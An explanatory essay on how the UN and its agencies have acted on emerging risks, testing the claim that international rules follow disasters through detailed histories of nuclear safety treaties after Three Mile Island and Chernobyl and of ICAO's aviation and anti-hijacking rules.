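# How the UN has acted on new risks, and why it has usually acted after disasters

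## What does it mean for the UN to act on a new risk?

Governments set up the United Nations (UN) in 1945 in the hope of preventing another world war, and it now has 193 member states. The UN and its programmes, agencies and related bodies are together called the UN system, which produces many of the international safety rules for aircraft, ships, nuclear reactors and epidemics. An emerging risk is a danger that comes from a new technology, a new use of an existing one or a changed environment, and for which states do not yet have adequate international rules. Civil aviation was an emerging risk in the 1940s, nuclear power was one in the 1950s, and artificial intelligence (AI) is one now.

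With one large exception, a UN body can bind a state only if that state has agreed to the rule, or at least to the procedure that produced it. The UN is therefore not a single regulator that can legislate when a new risk appears, and how it has acted on such risks has depended mostly on when governments were willing to agree.

### The bodies and their powers

Every member state has one vote in the General Assembly. Under the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, the Assembly may discuss almost any international question and make recommendations on it, but governments are legally free to ignore them. UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, says Assembly decisions still carry "the weight of world opinion". The exception is money, because the Assembly sets the UN's budget and each member's share of it. The Assembly can also commission studies, create subsidiary bodies and adopt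 the text of a treaty, which each state then decides whether to join. According to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*, members negotiate most resolutions informally and then pass them without a vote. This presumably gives reluctant states considerable influence over the wording.

The Security Council is the exception to the rule of consent, because states promise when they join the UN to carry out its decisions. It has fifteen members, five of them permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). A substantive decision needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. If the Council finds a threat to international peace, Chapter VII of the Charter allows it to order sanctions or authorise force.

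In April 2004 the Council used Chapter VII to do something close to legislating. *Resolution 1540 (2004)* ordered all states to pass and enforce laws against terrorists and other non-state groups making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance* traces the method to a 2001 resolution that required every country to adopt counter-terrorism laws. *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), a briefing from the London policy institute Chatham House, pointed out that this route is much faster than a treaty, but warned that results would depend largely on the monitoring committee and on the states that backed it. Such orders are rare. They require a threat to peace and no veto from any of the five permanent members, and a badly designed reactor or an airline with poor maintenance is not obviously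 such a threat. Outside Chapter VII, the Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state".

Most work on new dangers therefore happens outside the UN's main bodies, in programmes such as the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), founded in 1972. These programmes report to the General Assembly and depend on voluntary contributions. UNEP can study a problem, publicise it and bring governments together, and it hosts the secretariats of several environmental treaties, but it cannot impose rules.

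Specialised agencies are more independent. The three that matter most for safety are the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which deals with shipping, and the World Health Organization (WHO). Each has its own founding treaty, governing body and budget. The United Nations' *UN System Chart* describes them as "separate and independent from the United Nations", connected to it only by an agreement. The UN can recommend that they coordinate their policies but cannot order them to. Their delegates also often come from different ministries. For example, health ministries represent their countries in WHO's assembly. *UN Specialized Agencies and Governance for Global Risks*, a book chapter that argues for a much stronger UN, warns that one government can give contradictory instructions to different agencies.

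That chapter counts the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) among the specialised agencies, but the United Nations itself lists it as a "related organization", and a chart from the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, shows it reporting to both the General Assembly and the Security Council. It reports directly to the Council because the material in a power station is similar in some ways to the material in a bomb. Some treaties, such as the 1992 climate convention, also have their own secretariats and regular conferences of the states that have joined.

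### From expert report to binding convention

These bodies have a range of instruments, which form a rough ladder: the higher the rung, the more a state takes on.

The least binding way for the UN to act on a new risk is to publish an expert report, which obliges nobody to do anything. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is the best-known source of such reports, and in August 2025 the General Assembly created a similar scientific panel for AI to review existing research every year. The quality of a report depends on where its information comes from. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the UN University points out in the Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* that WHO, ICAO and the IAEA all rely on governments to assess their own risks and report back. Governments know their own circumstances best, but their reports vary in thoroughness,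 and some arrive late or incomplete.

A resolution, such as the General Assembly's on the safe use of AI, adds a political commitment. Guidelines describe in more detail what states should do, but states are still free not to follow them. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted guidelines on the ethics of AI in 2021. According to the Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025), the Assembly's resolution built on UNESCO's guidelines, so states do not always take these steps in order.

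Technical standards are harder to classify because they bind states only weakly. ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, and a new one typically takes about two years to get from first proposal to adoption. ICAO's governing Council can adopt them without sending a new treaty to every parliament. ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices* explains that a state may depart from a standard but must notify ICAO of the difference at once, and that this duty does not cover recommended practices. ICAO also calls the interpretation and application of its standards a "sovereign regulatory responsibility" of national authorities.

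Audits and peer reviews are two ways to check whether states do what they have promised. In an audit, an agency compares a country's practice with the agreed standards. In peer review, which is common in nuclear safety, experts from other countries inspect a country's safety practice, usually at its invitation and without any power to compel changes. An audit does not give the agency enforcement power either. ICAO, for example, audits countries but cannot close a country's airspace or shut down a route (Global Issues, *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency*, 2021).

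The highest level of action is a binding convention, a treaty that many states can join. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, "treaty", "convention" and "protocol" can all name binding agreements, and an agreement is binding if the parties meant to create legal rights and duties. States often agree first on a framework convention with general aims, then add a protocol with specific obligations, which is quicker than starting afresh. They did this for the ozone layer, with a convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

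The ladder ranks instruments by their legal force, not by how well they work. An airline whose government follows ICAO's standards closely may be safer than a reactor in a country that has ratified a nuclear convention but allows no inspections.

### How a treaty takes effect

Adopting a convention fixes its text but does not yet bind anyone. An international conference usually adopts a treaty by a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting, and an organisation such as the UN adopts one by a resolution of its representative body.

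States then sign the treaty. If it requires ratification, as large conventions normally do, signing shows that a state is willing to continue the process. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* states that this is not yet consent to be bound. The signatory must still refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state formally consents by ratifying the treaty, and the time between signing and ratifying allows its government to get approval at home and pass any laws it needs. A state that never signed can often join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

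Finally, the treaty enters into force. The Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022) explains that this often happens at a set time after a fixed number of states have ratified the treaty, and that it is then in force only for the states that have consented to it. Entry into force can take years. States concluded the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains these rules, in 1969, but it did not enter into force until January 1980. The General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and it is still not in force because its terms require every state on a particular list to ratify it first.

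Each convention has at least two dates, adoption and entry into force, and a disaster can fall between them. If governments adopt a text in a quiet year and rush to ratify it after an accident, the accident explains the ratifications but not the text. Adoption is the better date for judging what prompted a rule, because that is when governments agreed on it. Entry into force is when the rule began to protect anyone.

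### The claim that rules follow catastrophes

Many people who write about new technologies believe that governments agree on international rules only after a catastrophe. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, Chatham House, March 2026) makes the more careful claim that durable international regimes "rarely emerge through foresight alone" and more often follow systemic failure. Its examples include the nuclear safety rules made after the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 and the banking rules made after the financial crisis of 2007–08.

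They think experts had understood the risks for a long time, but that the failure made resistance collapse and doing nothing politically unacceptable. They expect rapid progress on AI governance to need a similar shock, and advise governments to have draft treaties ready for it. They also concede that past crises "have not reliably produced good governance".

Sam Daws, a former UN official, had reached a compatible conclusion in *How to save the world*, a 2019 report for Together First, a campaign on global risks. Daws found that internationally agreed plans already existed for most catastrophic risks, but that conflicts over interests, priorities and resources were delaying them. If this is right, there is no shortage of warnings or ideas.

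Read literally, the Chatham House version includes the word "alone", so no case in which a disaster played some part can contradict it, and nearly every safety rule has a disaster somewhere in its past. Ships sink and aircraft crash every year, so a new shipping or aviation rule will almost always come after an accident, whether or not the accident had anything to do with it. A fair test must therefore require a triggering event, meaning the evidence indicates that states would not have adopted the rule when they did without that event.

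The paper's evidence cannot show how common such events are, because all three of its case studies begin with a crisis: the financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. These cases can show how a crisis leads to new rules, or fails to, but not how often rules are made without one. The main banking reforms also came from bodies outside the UN system, so they are at best indirect evidence about UN agencies.

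### What a disaster might explain

The claim also combines three questions: why states founded a body, why they gave it further powers, and why a particular rule was adopted when it was. The answers can differ even within one organisation. States founded the UN in response to a catastrophe, and *Global governance and global catastrophic risks* describes its founding idea as avoiding another war on the scale of the Second World War. ICAO began with a forecast, since the United States called the 1944 Chicago conference that led to it "in anticipation of the growing popularity" of air travel, according to UN News' *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency*. That origin does not explain why ICAO later began to audit its members, or why it adopted a given standard when it did. Similarly, Chernobyl cannot explain why the IAEA exists, since the agency was nearly thirty years old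 by then, but it may well explain the dates of the conventions that states negotiated there afterwards.

Wilkinson and colleagues come close to this distinction when they observe that reform after a crisis works best where institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist, which means somebody had to build them before the crisis.

For the date of a given rule, there are four possible sequences:

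1. Rule before any harm: states act on a forecast or an argument, when the danger has not yet hurt anyone.
2. Rule after a measured warning: scientists or inspectors detect that something is going wrong, and states act on the measurements before a disaster happens.
3. Text proposed early but adopted after a disaster: a draft or a detailed proposal already exists, and governments take it up only once the disaster has happened.
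4. No text until after a disaster: governments begin to write the rule only then.

Rules that precede any harm, or that follow a measured warning, count against the claim that the UN usually acts after disasters. Rules that nobody had drafted before the disaster support it most strongly. Rules drafted before a disaster but adopted after it are harder to classify. People on both sides can cite them, because someone foresaw the need for the rules but they won enough votes only after the disaster. Such cases should be common if Wilkinson and colleagues are right that experts usually understand a danger long before governments act on it. Telling them apart from rules drafted after the disaster requires the drafts and some record of who had refused them and why, as well as a list of accidents and treaties with their dates.

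## How did nuclear safety come under international rules?

Nuclear power suits this test unusually well because the early drafts survive, along with a record of who refused them. Much of that record comes from David Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997). Fischer helped negotiate the IAEA's founding Statute and then worked at the agency until the early 1980s. He is frank about its failures, though he probably has more sympathy for the officials who proposed stronger rules than for the governments that rejected them.

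### Safety powers before any accident

The IAEA grew out of a speech to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953, in which President Eisenhower proposed an agency for the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The idea became known as "Atoms for Peace". Eighty-one countries approved the agency's Statute unanimously in October 1956, and it began work in 1957. Fischer traces its creation to the "deep fears and great expectations" that came with nuclear energy. The fears were mainly about the bomb. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki therefore contributed to the agency's creation, but no accident at a civilian power station did, since hardly any such stations were running.

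Even so, the Statute allowed the IAEA to require health and safety measures in any project it assisted, and to send inspectors to check compliance. The drafters expected countries to get most of their nuclear fuel and equipment through the agency, which would apply its safety rules to what it supplied. Fischer argues that if this had happened, the rules would have become legally binding in much of the world, including industrial countries. The commission that prepared the agency's opening planned to recruit safety inspectors. In March 1960 the Board of Governors, a group of member governments that directs the agency's work, approved the first set of measures, which allowed up to two safety inspections a year of each assisted operation.

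Governments had granted this safety power before any disaster, but it was hardly used, and they let it lapse over two quiet decades. The IAEA did not become the usual supplier, so it could impose its measures on only a limited number of projects. It carried out a few safety inspections in the early 1960s with whatever staff was available, and never formally appointed a safety inspector. In February 1976 the Board replaced routine inspections with advisory missions, which needed the state's agreement. According to a legal history that Fischer quotes, the agency had "waived its statutory right" to routine checks.

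Meanwhile, the agency's staff had issued eight sets of recommendations by the end of 1961, on subjects such as the safe running of research reactors and the disposal of radioactive waste at sea. Their regulations for transporting radioactive material had more influence than most. The IAEA's *International Legal Framework for Nuclear Safety* (2022) traces the present ICAO and IMO rules on such cargo to the 1961 version. The 1962 radiation standards drew on the work of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent scientific body founded before the Second World War, so experts had already been studying the harm from radiation for decades.

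Governments also negotiated binding nuclear treaties without waiting for a disaster. In 1963 they adopted a convention in Vienna on liability, which makes a plant's operator solely responsible for paying for an accident. A second convention followed in 1979 on the physical protection of nuclear material, meaning protection against theft and sabotage. Both were slow to take effect. The liability convention entered into force only in 1977, according to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* (1987), a review for the IAEA's magazine, and Fischer adds that for years no country with a significant nuclear power programme joined it. The physical protection convention needed 21 ratifications and took almost seven years to get them.

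Even so, these treaties show that governments sometimes act before a disaster. They agreed in advance on who pays for an accident and how to guard a shipment, but not on how a country should run its own reactors, although the IAEA's staff had been arguing for a convention on that since the 1960s. Fischer finds it an anomaly that the agency had promoted conventions on related questions but none on "the core issue".

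### Codes that no one had to follow

By 1974 utilities were ordering 25 to 35 new plants a year, many of them the first in their country, and governments kept asking the IAEA to assess whether particular projects were safe. The agency decided to get international agreement on technical principles and publish them, rather than keep a standing team of experts to examine each project. By 1986 the resulting Nuclear Safety Standards programme (NUSS) had produced five codes and 55 more detailed guides on how to regulate, site, design and operate a nuclear power station.

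Some Western European safety experts resisted even this. There were suspicions, which Fischer considers unfounded, that the programme was a disguised way to impose American standards on the growing French and German industries. In 1974 the Board decided that the codes should be recommendations rather than binding on states. Governments reconsidered the question in the 1980s and reached the same decision.

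It is hard to tell how much this mattered in practice. In 1987, 47 member states replied to an IAEA questionnaire, and their answers indicated that their regulatory bodies generally conformed to the relevant recommendations. This is some evidence that states follow good advice without being obliged to. However, the states were reporting on themselves, and the questions were about the purposes and functions of regulators. It is easier to meet recommendations about these, at least on paper, than about the condition of a reactor.

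### Three Mile Island and the treaties that governments refused

On 28 March 1979 one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and its core partly melted, because a valve was faulty and the operators repeatedly misunderstood what was happening. The building around the reactor held, no significant amount of radiation escaped and nobody was physically hurt. But this was the first major accident at a civilian nuclear power station, and it badly damaged the industry's reputation. In 1979 customers worldwide cancelled 14 reactor orders and placed only eight.

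Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's Director General, called in a group of leading safety experts. They concluded that a country with less experience and money than the United States would have had great difficulty coping with such an accident alone. With their help, the IAEA's staff drew up recommendations on notifying other countries promptly after an accident and on mutual assistance. Eklund wanted an international convention on each.

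The Board refused, saying that clear guidelines would be enough. It welcomed a larger safety programme as long as voluntary contributions paid for the expansion in 1979, but it was more guarded about adding permanent staff and raising the regular budget. France, West Germany, Canada and the United Kingdom stressed that national authorities were ultimately responsible for nuclear safety. The United States, where the accident had just happened, expressed strong reservations about international agreements on the subject for the same reason.

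The guidelines took almost six years. According to the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984), the Board asked for a study in February 1982, experts met that summer and again in April 1983, and the agency printed the text in January 1984. The text is a model agreement for states to adapt, and using it does not oblige a state to request, accept, offer or provide help. The guidelines on notification came last. Experts from 19 countries, including the Soviet Union, met in May 1984, and the IAEA published its *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) the following January.

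International rules on nuclear safety developed slowly, although governments had texts they could use for emergency arrangements long before Chernobyl. The IAEA had a plan for arranging help after radiation accidents from 1959, and in 1963 it signed an emergency assistance agreement with Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. In 1967 it circulated model agreements for others to copy. From 1977, some European countries signed bilateral agreements on notification and assistance.

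### What Three Mile Island did change

The Three Mile Island accident had more effect on incident reporting than on treaties. The IAEA had long wanted a global system for reporting accidents and smaller incidents at power stations, so that operators could learn from each other's mistakes. It had met resistance, apparently because companies considered the information confidential and because reports might show that a particular design or plant was accident-prone. The Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the OECD group of mostly rich countries, began work on its own system in 1978. The accident added impetus, and a trial began in January 1980. In 1983 the IAEA opened the system to all its interested members. Operators and regulators have since had access to roughly 150 incident reports a year, though each country chooses which events to report.

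In 1982 the IAEA also began to offer Operational Safety Review Teams. In each team, five or six experts from various countries and two or three IAEA staff spend about three weeks at a power station, examine how the managers run it and send the government their recommendations. The first team went to South Korea in 1983. Until Chernobyl the hosts were mostly developing countries, though France was an exception. Industrialised countries with large nuclear programmes still tended to think the IAEA's safety work was for the benefit of others.

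After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to collect and evaluate reports of incidents at all their plants and share the lessons. The accident also hastened reform in some other countries, where governments moved responsibility for safety from the agency that promoted nuclear energy to an independent regulator. Fischer wrote in 1997 that power stations in OECD and developing countries had gone 18 years without another serious accident. He partly credits the lessons of 1979, which seems reasonable, but serious accidents are so rare that 18 years without one is limited evidence.

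The Soviet nuclear industry apparently learned little from the accident. Accidents at two of its own reactors, one at Leningrad in 1975 and the other at Chernobyl's Unit 1 in 1982, had exposed major weaknesses in the RBMK, a Soviet reactor type. In 1983 engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered a design fault in the RBMK's control rods, but nobody corrected it and the information did not reach other plants.

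### Chernobyl, from April to October 1986

On the night of 25–26 April 1986, the operators of Chernobyl's Unit 4, an RBMK reactor in Soviet Ukraine, were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could power essential equipment until the emergency diesel generators started. To continue the test, they switched off safety systems and, against their own rules, withdrew most of the control rods. At 01:24 the power surged, and when they reinserted the rods to stop the reaction, the reactor's faulty design probably made the surge worse. Explosions destroyed the reactor, and a fire carried radioactive material into the atmosphere. About thirty people died in the first months, and the authorities evacuated some 116,000 people that year.

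The radioactive cloud spread first over northern and central Europe and then over the rest of the continent. The Soviet government did not announce the accident for more than two days. This was the situation Eklund's convention on notification would have covered, and governments now moved fast:

- **21 May:** the IAEA's Board called for government experts to draft two conventions, on early notification and on assistance.
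- **21 July to 15 August:** experts from 62 countries met in Vienna and agreed on both texts.
- **26 September:** a special session of the General Conference, in which all members of the IAEA have a seat, adopted both conventions by consensus. Fifty states signed at once.
- **27 October:** the notification convention entered into force.
- **26 February 1987:** the assistance convention followed.

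Governments had adopted in five months what the Board had refused seven years earlier. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) entered into force quickly partly because it needed the consent of only three states. All three consented on the day it opened for signature, and the treaty became law for them thirty days later. The physical protection convention had needed the consent of 21 states.

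Moving so quickly also meant accepting narrower rules. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) includes a record of the experts' final meeting, where they argued mostly about which accidents a state would have to report. Italy wanted the duty to cover every significant release of radioactive material, whether or not it crossed a border. Sweden and France would have liked to include accidents with nuclear weapons. The American expert said that until the previous day he had been instructed to oppose even an implicit mention of weapons. The chairman got everyone but Italy to agree by adding an article under which states "may" report other nuclear accidents. The United States, the Soviet Union, China and the United Kingdom indicated that they would report weapons accidents voluntarily.

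At the September conference, the Netherlands proposed that states voluntarily report any accident that led to emergency measures outside the plant. The proposal went to the Board for later discussion. Hans Blix, who had succeeded Eklund in 1981, told reporters that the text was "the common denominator that was achievable today".

### How different was the treaty from the guidelines?

The 1986 notification treaty closely follows the guidelines of January 1985, in places almost word for word.

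| | Guidelines, 1985 | Notification convention, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Advice for neighbouring states that want to make an agreement | Binding on every state that joins |
| Reportable event | A possible or actual release that might cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance" | An accident with an actual or likely release that has crossed or may cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state |
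| Whom to tell | The neighbouring state | All states that are or may be physically affected, and the IAEA |
| When | "Forthwith", if emergency planning zones reach across the border | "Forthwith" |
| What to tell them | The plant, the nature and time of the accident, the release, the weather, measurements, protective measures | Nearly the same list |
| Disputes | No procedure | Negotiation, then arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless a state has opted out |

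Apart from its legal force, the convention differs from the guidelines mainly in which countries a state must tell. Chernobyl was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest foreign country, so no emergency planning zone around it would have reached one. A Soviet official who read the guidelines literally might have concluded that they did not apply. Sweden, one of the countries under the cloud, had no land border with the Soviet Union. The convention covers distant countries and lets them get the information from a central office in Vienna.

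The assistance convention adds less. A state asked for help must promptly decide and say whether it can give any, but it has no duty to help.

The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* reported two answers from the September conference to whether the notification treaty would have made a difference in April 1986. Blix said that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation". His point was reasonable, since Soviet experts had helped to write the guidelines and their government had then kept silent. Boris Shcherbina, the deputy premier who led the Soviet delegation, attributed the delay to a failure to grasp the scale of the accident and realise that contamination would cross Soviet borders.

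If Shcherbina's account is true, the treaty might have changed little, because a state must report an accident only when a release may affect another country, and the state that had the accident is the first to judge whether it may. The Italian expert had objected to this in August, arguing that a state should have to report until it was clear that no other country would be affected. Shcherbina had an obvious interest in presenting the silence as a mistake, but the treaty has this weakness even if his account is false.

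Franz-Nikolaus Flakus and Larry Johnson, two IAEA officials, wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1998) that no state had yet needed to invoke the notification convention formally. Governments wrote the assistance convention with a reactor explosion in mind, but it has been most useful in smaller emergencies. Brazil invoked it within months, after a radiation accident in the city of Goiânia in 1987, and the IAEA went on to co-ordinate help for countries from El Salvador to Viet Nam.

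### Operators, peer review and the 1994 convention

The two conventions of 1986 deal with what happens after an accident and do not require anyone to run a reactor safely. At the September conference Blix said that the IAEA would consider mandatory minimum safety standards, and that its visits to power stations would rise from three a year to about 12 in 1987 and 20 by 1988. According to Fischer, the number of Operational Safety Review Teams rose only from six in 1986 to 11 in 1989, then settled at five to seven a year. Still, four of the six requests in 1986 came from industrialised countries, which had seldom asked before. By the end of 1995 the teams had visited 69 plants in 28 countries.

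In 1988–89 the operators again acted on their own. Managers of nuclear power stations throughout the world formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), modelled on INPO, to exchange information about running plants safely. As recently as 1986, managers on the two sides of the Cold War had shared very little about their mistakes. WANO has its headquarters in London and held its first meeting in Moscow in May 1989.

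States took eight years after Chernobyl to agree on binding rules for the safety of reactors themselves. In September 1991, at an IAEA conference on the safety of nuclear power, the German environment minister Klaus Töpfer proposed a convention, and Blix supported him. A working group of legal and technical experts met seven times between May 1992 and early 1994. A diplomatic conference approved the text in June 1994, states began signing it that September, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety entered into force on 24 October 1996.

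The Convention on Nuclear Safety applies to civilian power stations on land. Each party must have laws on nuclear safety, a licensing system and a regulator separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. It must review the safety of its existing plants and urgently make any improvements they need. If those improvements cannot be made, the government must shut the plant down as soon as practically possible.

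The convention provides for no inspectors or penalties. Every three years each party reports on how it has met its obligations, the other parties read the report and send questions, and all of them meet in Vienna to discuss the reports. Flakus and Johnson call this an "incentive" convention, meaning that states are supposed to improve because they must explain themselves to their peers. The drafters also left out the NUSS codes because they feared that a treaty would freeze technical standards that engineers would need to revise many times. The worry is sensible, since amending a treaty is slow, but leaving out the codes also suited governments that had been refusing binding standards since 1974.

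Chernobyl is part of the explanation for the 1994 convention, but whether it explains the date is much less certain than for the conventions of 1986. The IAEA's staff had wanted such a treaty for about thirty years, and Fischer credits Three Mile Island and Chernobyl with eventually making governments more receptive. By 1991, however, the Cold War had also ended, and the governments of East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had become able to discuss safety problems at their older Soviet-designed reactors openly. IAEA teams had investigated those problems in 1990, after Chernobyl cast doubt on the reactors.

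### Fukushima and the regime in 2026

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the electricity at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japan was a party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety and had been reporting to the other parties for more than a decade. Yet its regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The convention was meant to end this kind of arrangement, but peer review had not been enough to change it in Japan.

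In September 2011 the IAEA's members responded by endorsing an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety instead of adopting a new treaty. The plan encouraged states to reassess their plants and invite more reviews, but did not oblige them to. According to the IAEA, emergency communication then improved, national preparedness was reviewed more often, and the agency gained a stronger role in analysing an accident and informing the public while it is still happening. This role goes beyond the 1986 conventions, under which the IAEA mainly passes on what a government has told it.

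In 2013 Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. It would have required states to design new plants to avoid releases that contaminate the surroundings for years, and to apply the same objective to existing plants when deciding on improvements. The second requirement was the contentious one, because it could mean expensive work on old reactors. The parties agreed in 2014 to hold a diplomatic conference on the proposal, but the United States and others objected, and the conference did not reach consensus on the amendment when it met in February 2015. The parties instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which has much the same aims and asks for "reasonably practicable" improvements at existing plants. Its principles guide states but are not legally binding. The parties undertook to discuss their progress in the regular peer reviews.

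That is still roughly how the regime works. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) lists 98 parties to the convention, about twice as many as in 1998. The French regulator ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) reports that 87 of them took part in the latest meeting, in Vienna from 13 to 24 April 2026. The industry remains closely involved, and INPO helped to prepare the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), which the American government submitted for review. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties to the notification convention, including a few international organisations, and Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan joined in 2025.

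The peer reviews can be gentle. Lithuania's regulator, VATESI, reported in *Lithuania's success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* that everyone at the 2026 meeting agreed the country was properly fulfilling its obligations. The meeting's summary report, which the parties adopted by consensus, mentions the difficulty of keeping skilled staff in the industry. A procedure that requires consensus is better at identifying shared problems like this than at naming a country with a dangerous plant.

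The convention also does not deal adequately with war. Russian forces have occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant since March 2022, and the UK government told the meeting that their presence prevents Ukraine's authorities from regulating the plant effectively. The convention makes the state with jurisdiction over a plant responsible for it, and its drafters evidently assumed that the state's inspectors would have access.

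### What did Chernobyl change?

The evidence that Chernobyl led to the 1986 conventions is about as strong as historical evidence gets, because the same organisation considered the same two proposals before and after the disaster. In 1979, just after the serious accident at Three Mile Island, the Board decided that guidelines would be enough. Within four weeks of the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, it asked for treaties. Chernobyl was therefore a triggering event in the strict sense, and the conventions belong with the texts that someone proposed early and governments adopted only after a disaster. The comparison also shows that an accident alone is not enough. Three Mile Island frightened people across the Western world, but it sent no fallout across a border.

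Mikhail Gorbachev's coming to power in 1985 may also have helped, since an earlier Soviet government might have blocked the treaties. Fischer describes the Soviet experts as remarkably open when they met their foreign colleagues the August after the accident. But the change in Moscow cannot explain why the United States, which had expressed strong reservations in 1979, signed on the first day. Nothing in the guidelines suggests that they were a step towards a treaty that would have come anyway. The experts of 1984 were writing for neighbours who might one day want a bilateral agreement, and the Board had shown no sign of wanting more.

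Much of the international safety system that people now associate with Chernobyl existed before the accident. The IAEA's safety codes were nearly complete, its review teams had been visiting power stations for three years, incident reports were circulating, and the wording of the notification treaty had been printed in a booklet. Without this work, governments could hardly have finished two treaties in five months. The earlier work was partly a response to Three Mile Island and partly a response to a boom in reactor orders.

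Fischer thinks that governments with advanced nuclear industries generally kept the IAEA at a distance while all was well and gave it more to do when things went badly. The waiver of 1976 fits this pattern, as does the growth of the safety programme after 1979 and again after 1986. But the additions were mostly duties to inform, report and explain. Governments wrote a right of routine inspection into the Statute in 1956, gave it up twenty years later, and did not restore it after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl or Fukushima.

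## How did international oversight of civil aviation develop?

In November 1944, during the Second World War, delegates from 54 countries met in Chicago to plan for the air traffic they expected after the war. On 7 December they adopted the Convention on International Civil Aviation (the Chicago Convention), which created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and entered into force on 4 April 1947. *Aviation Safety and ICAO* (Huang, 2009), a thesis by a member of ICAO's legal staff, traces the organisation's safety role to the convention, which gives ICAO the task of ensuring the "safe and orderly growth" of international aviation. The conference was prompted by pilots' and controllers' need for common procedures for flights across borders, not by an air disaster.

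Governments had also given the IAEA safety powers before any reactor accident, but then let them lapse. They kept using ICAO's powers, probably because an airline that flies abroad depends on the trust of other governments. Under the Chicago Convention, a country has to recognise another's pilot licences and aircraft certificates only if the requirements for issuing them meet ICAO's minimum standards.

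### What a standard obliges a state to do

ICAO's Council, which now consists of 36 of the 193 member states, adopts standards by a two-thirds vote and publishes them as annexes to the convention. A state may depart from a standard if it notifies ICAO, but it cannot opt out of ICAO's rules of the air over the high seas.

A 1981 dispute over dangerous cargo shows how the system works. ICAO's experts had written a detailed manual and expected about a tenth of it to change every year, but amending an annex normally took 18 to 24 months. The Council therefore adopted a single standard requiring states to comply with the manual, and kept the power to update the manual itself by a simple majority. The United States had wanted a recommendation instead, because under American law the government had to issue its own regulations before it could enforce the details. It formally notified ICAO that its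 rules differed from the standard. According to Huang, it was the only country to have done so as of January 2007.

Many standards state only an aim. The annex on airworthiness, for example, requires designers of anti-collision lights to consider the conditions in which the lights will operate. The specifications are in a manual that no state has to follow, so uniformity depends partly on states choosing to follow it.

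### Treaties against hijacking and sabotage

ICAO's standards mostly concern the ordinary hazards of flying. Governments negotiated separate treaties to deal with attacks on aircraft, and the first of these was more about a gap in the law than about terrorism.

In 1950 an American court heard the case of a man named Cordova, who had got into a drunken fight on a flight from Puerto Rico to New York. Other passengers crowded to the back to watch, which made the aircraft tail-heavy, and when the pilot intervened, Cordova bit his shoulder. The judge ruled that the court had no jurisdiction because the American aircraft had been over the high seas. In 1959 ICAO's legal committee recommended a treaty to close such gaps, and states adopted one in Tokyo in 1963. It requires each state to establish jurisdiction over offences on its own aircraft and allows the captain to restrain dangerous passengers.

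The International Peace Institute's *International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO)* attributes the 1959 proposal to an increase in hijackings. Hijackings may have contributed, but they were still rare, with no more than six in any year between 1930 and 1967, according to figures that Huang cites. Delegates in Tokyo hastily added an article on hijacking, which only required states to help return the aircraft to its captain and let the passengers continue their journey. States did not have to treat hijacking as a crime or extradite anyone for it.

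Hijackings then rose sharply, from 38 in 1968 to 82 in 1969, and hijackers seized another 86 aircraft in the first nine months of 1970. In September 1970 alone, they seized and destroyed four large airliners. Delegates met in The Hague on 1 December and had agreed on a convention by 16 December. Under its much stricter rule, a state that finds a suspected hijacker on its territory must either extradite the person or submit the case to its own prosecutors.

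The Soviet Union and the United States both wanted severe punishment and no exemption for political motives. A text requiring states to submit a case for prosecution "whatever the motive" passed by 46 votes to 10, with 13 abstentions. But some governments still wanted to keep their right to grant political asylum, even though the crisis had affected more than 8,000 passengers in nine months. On the last day, the delegates settled for vaguer wording.

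The September hijackings probably helped the delegates to finish, but the process had begun earlier. ICAO's Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, had already concluded in 1968 that the Tokyo treaty was not a complete remedy. Governments acted because of a growing number of hijackings, most of which killed nobody.

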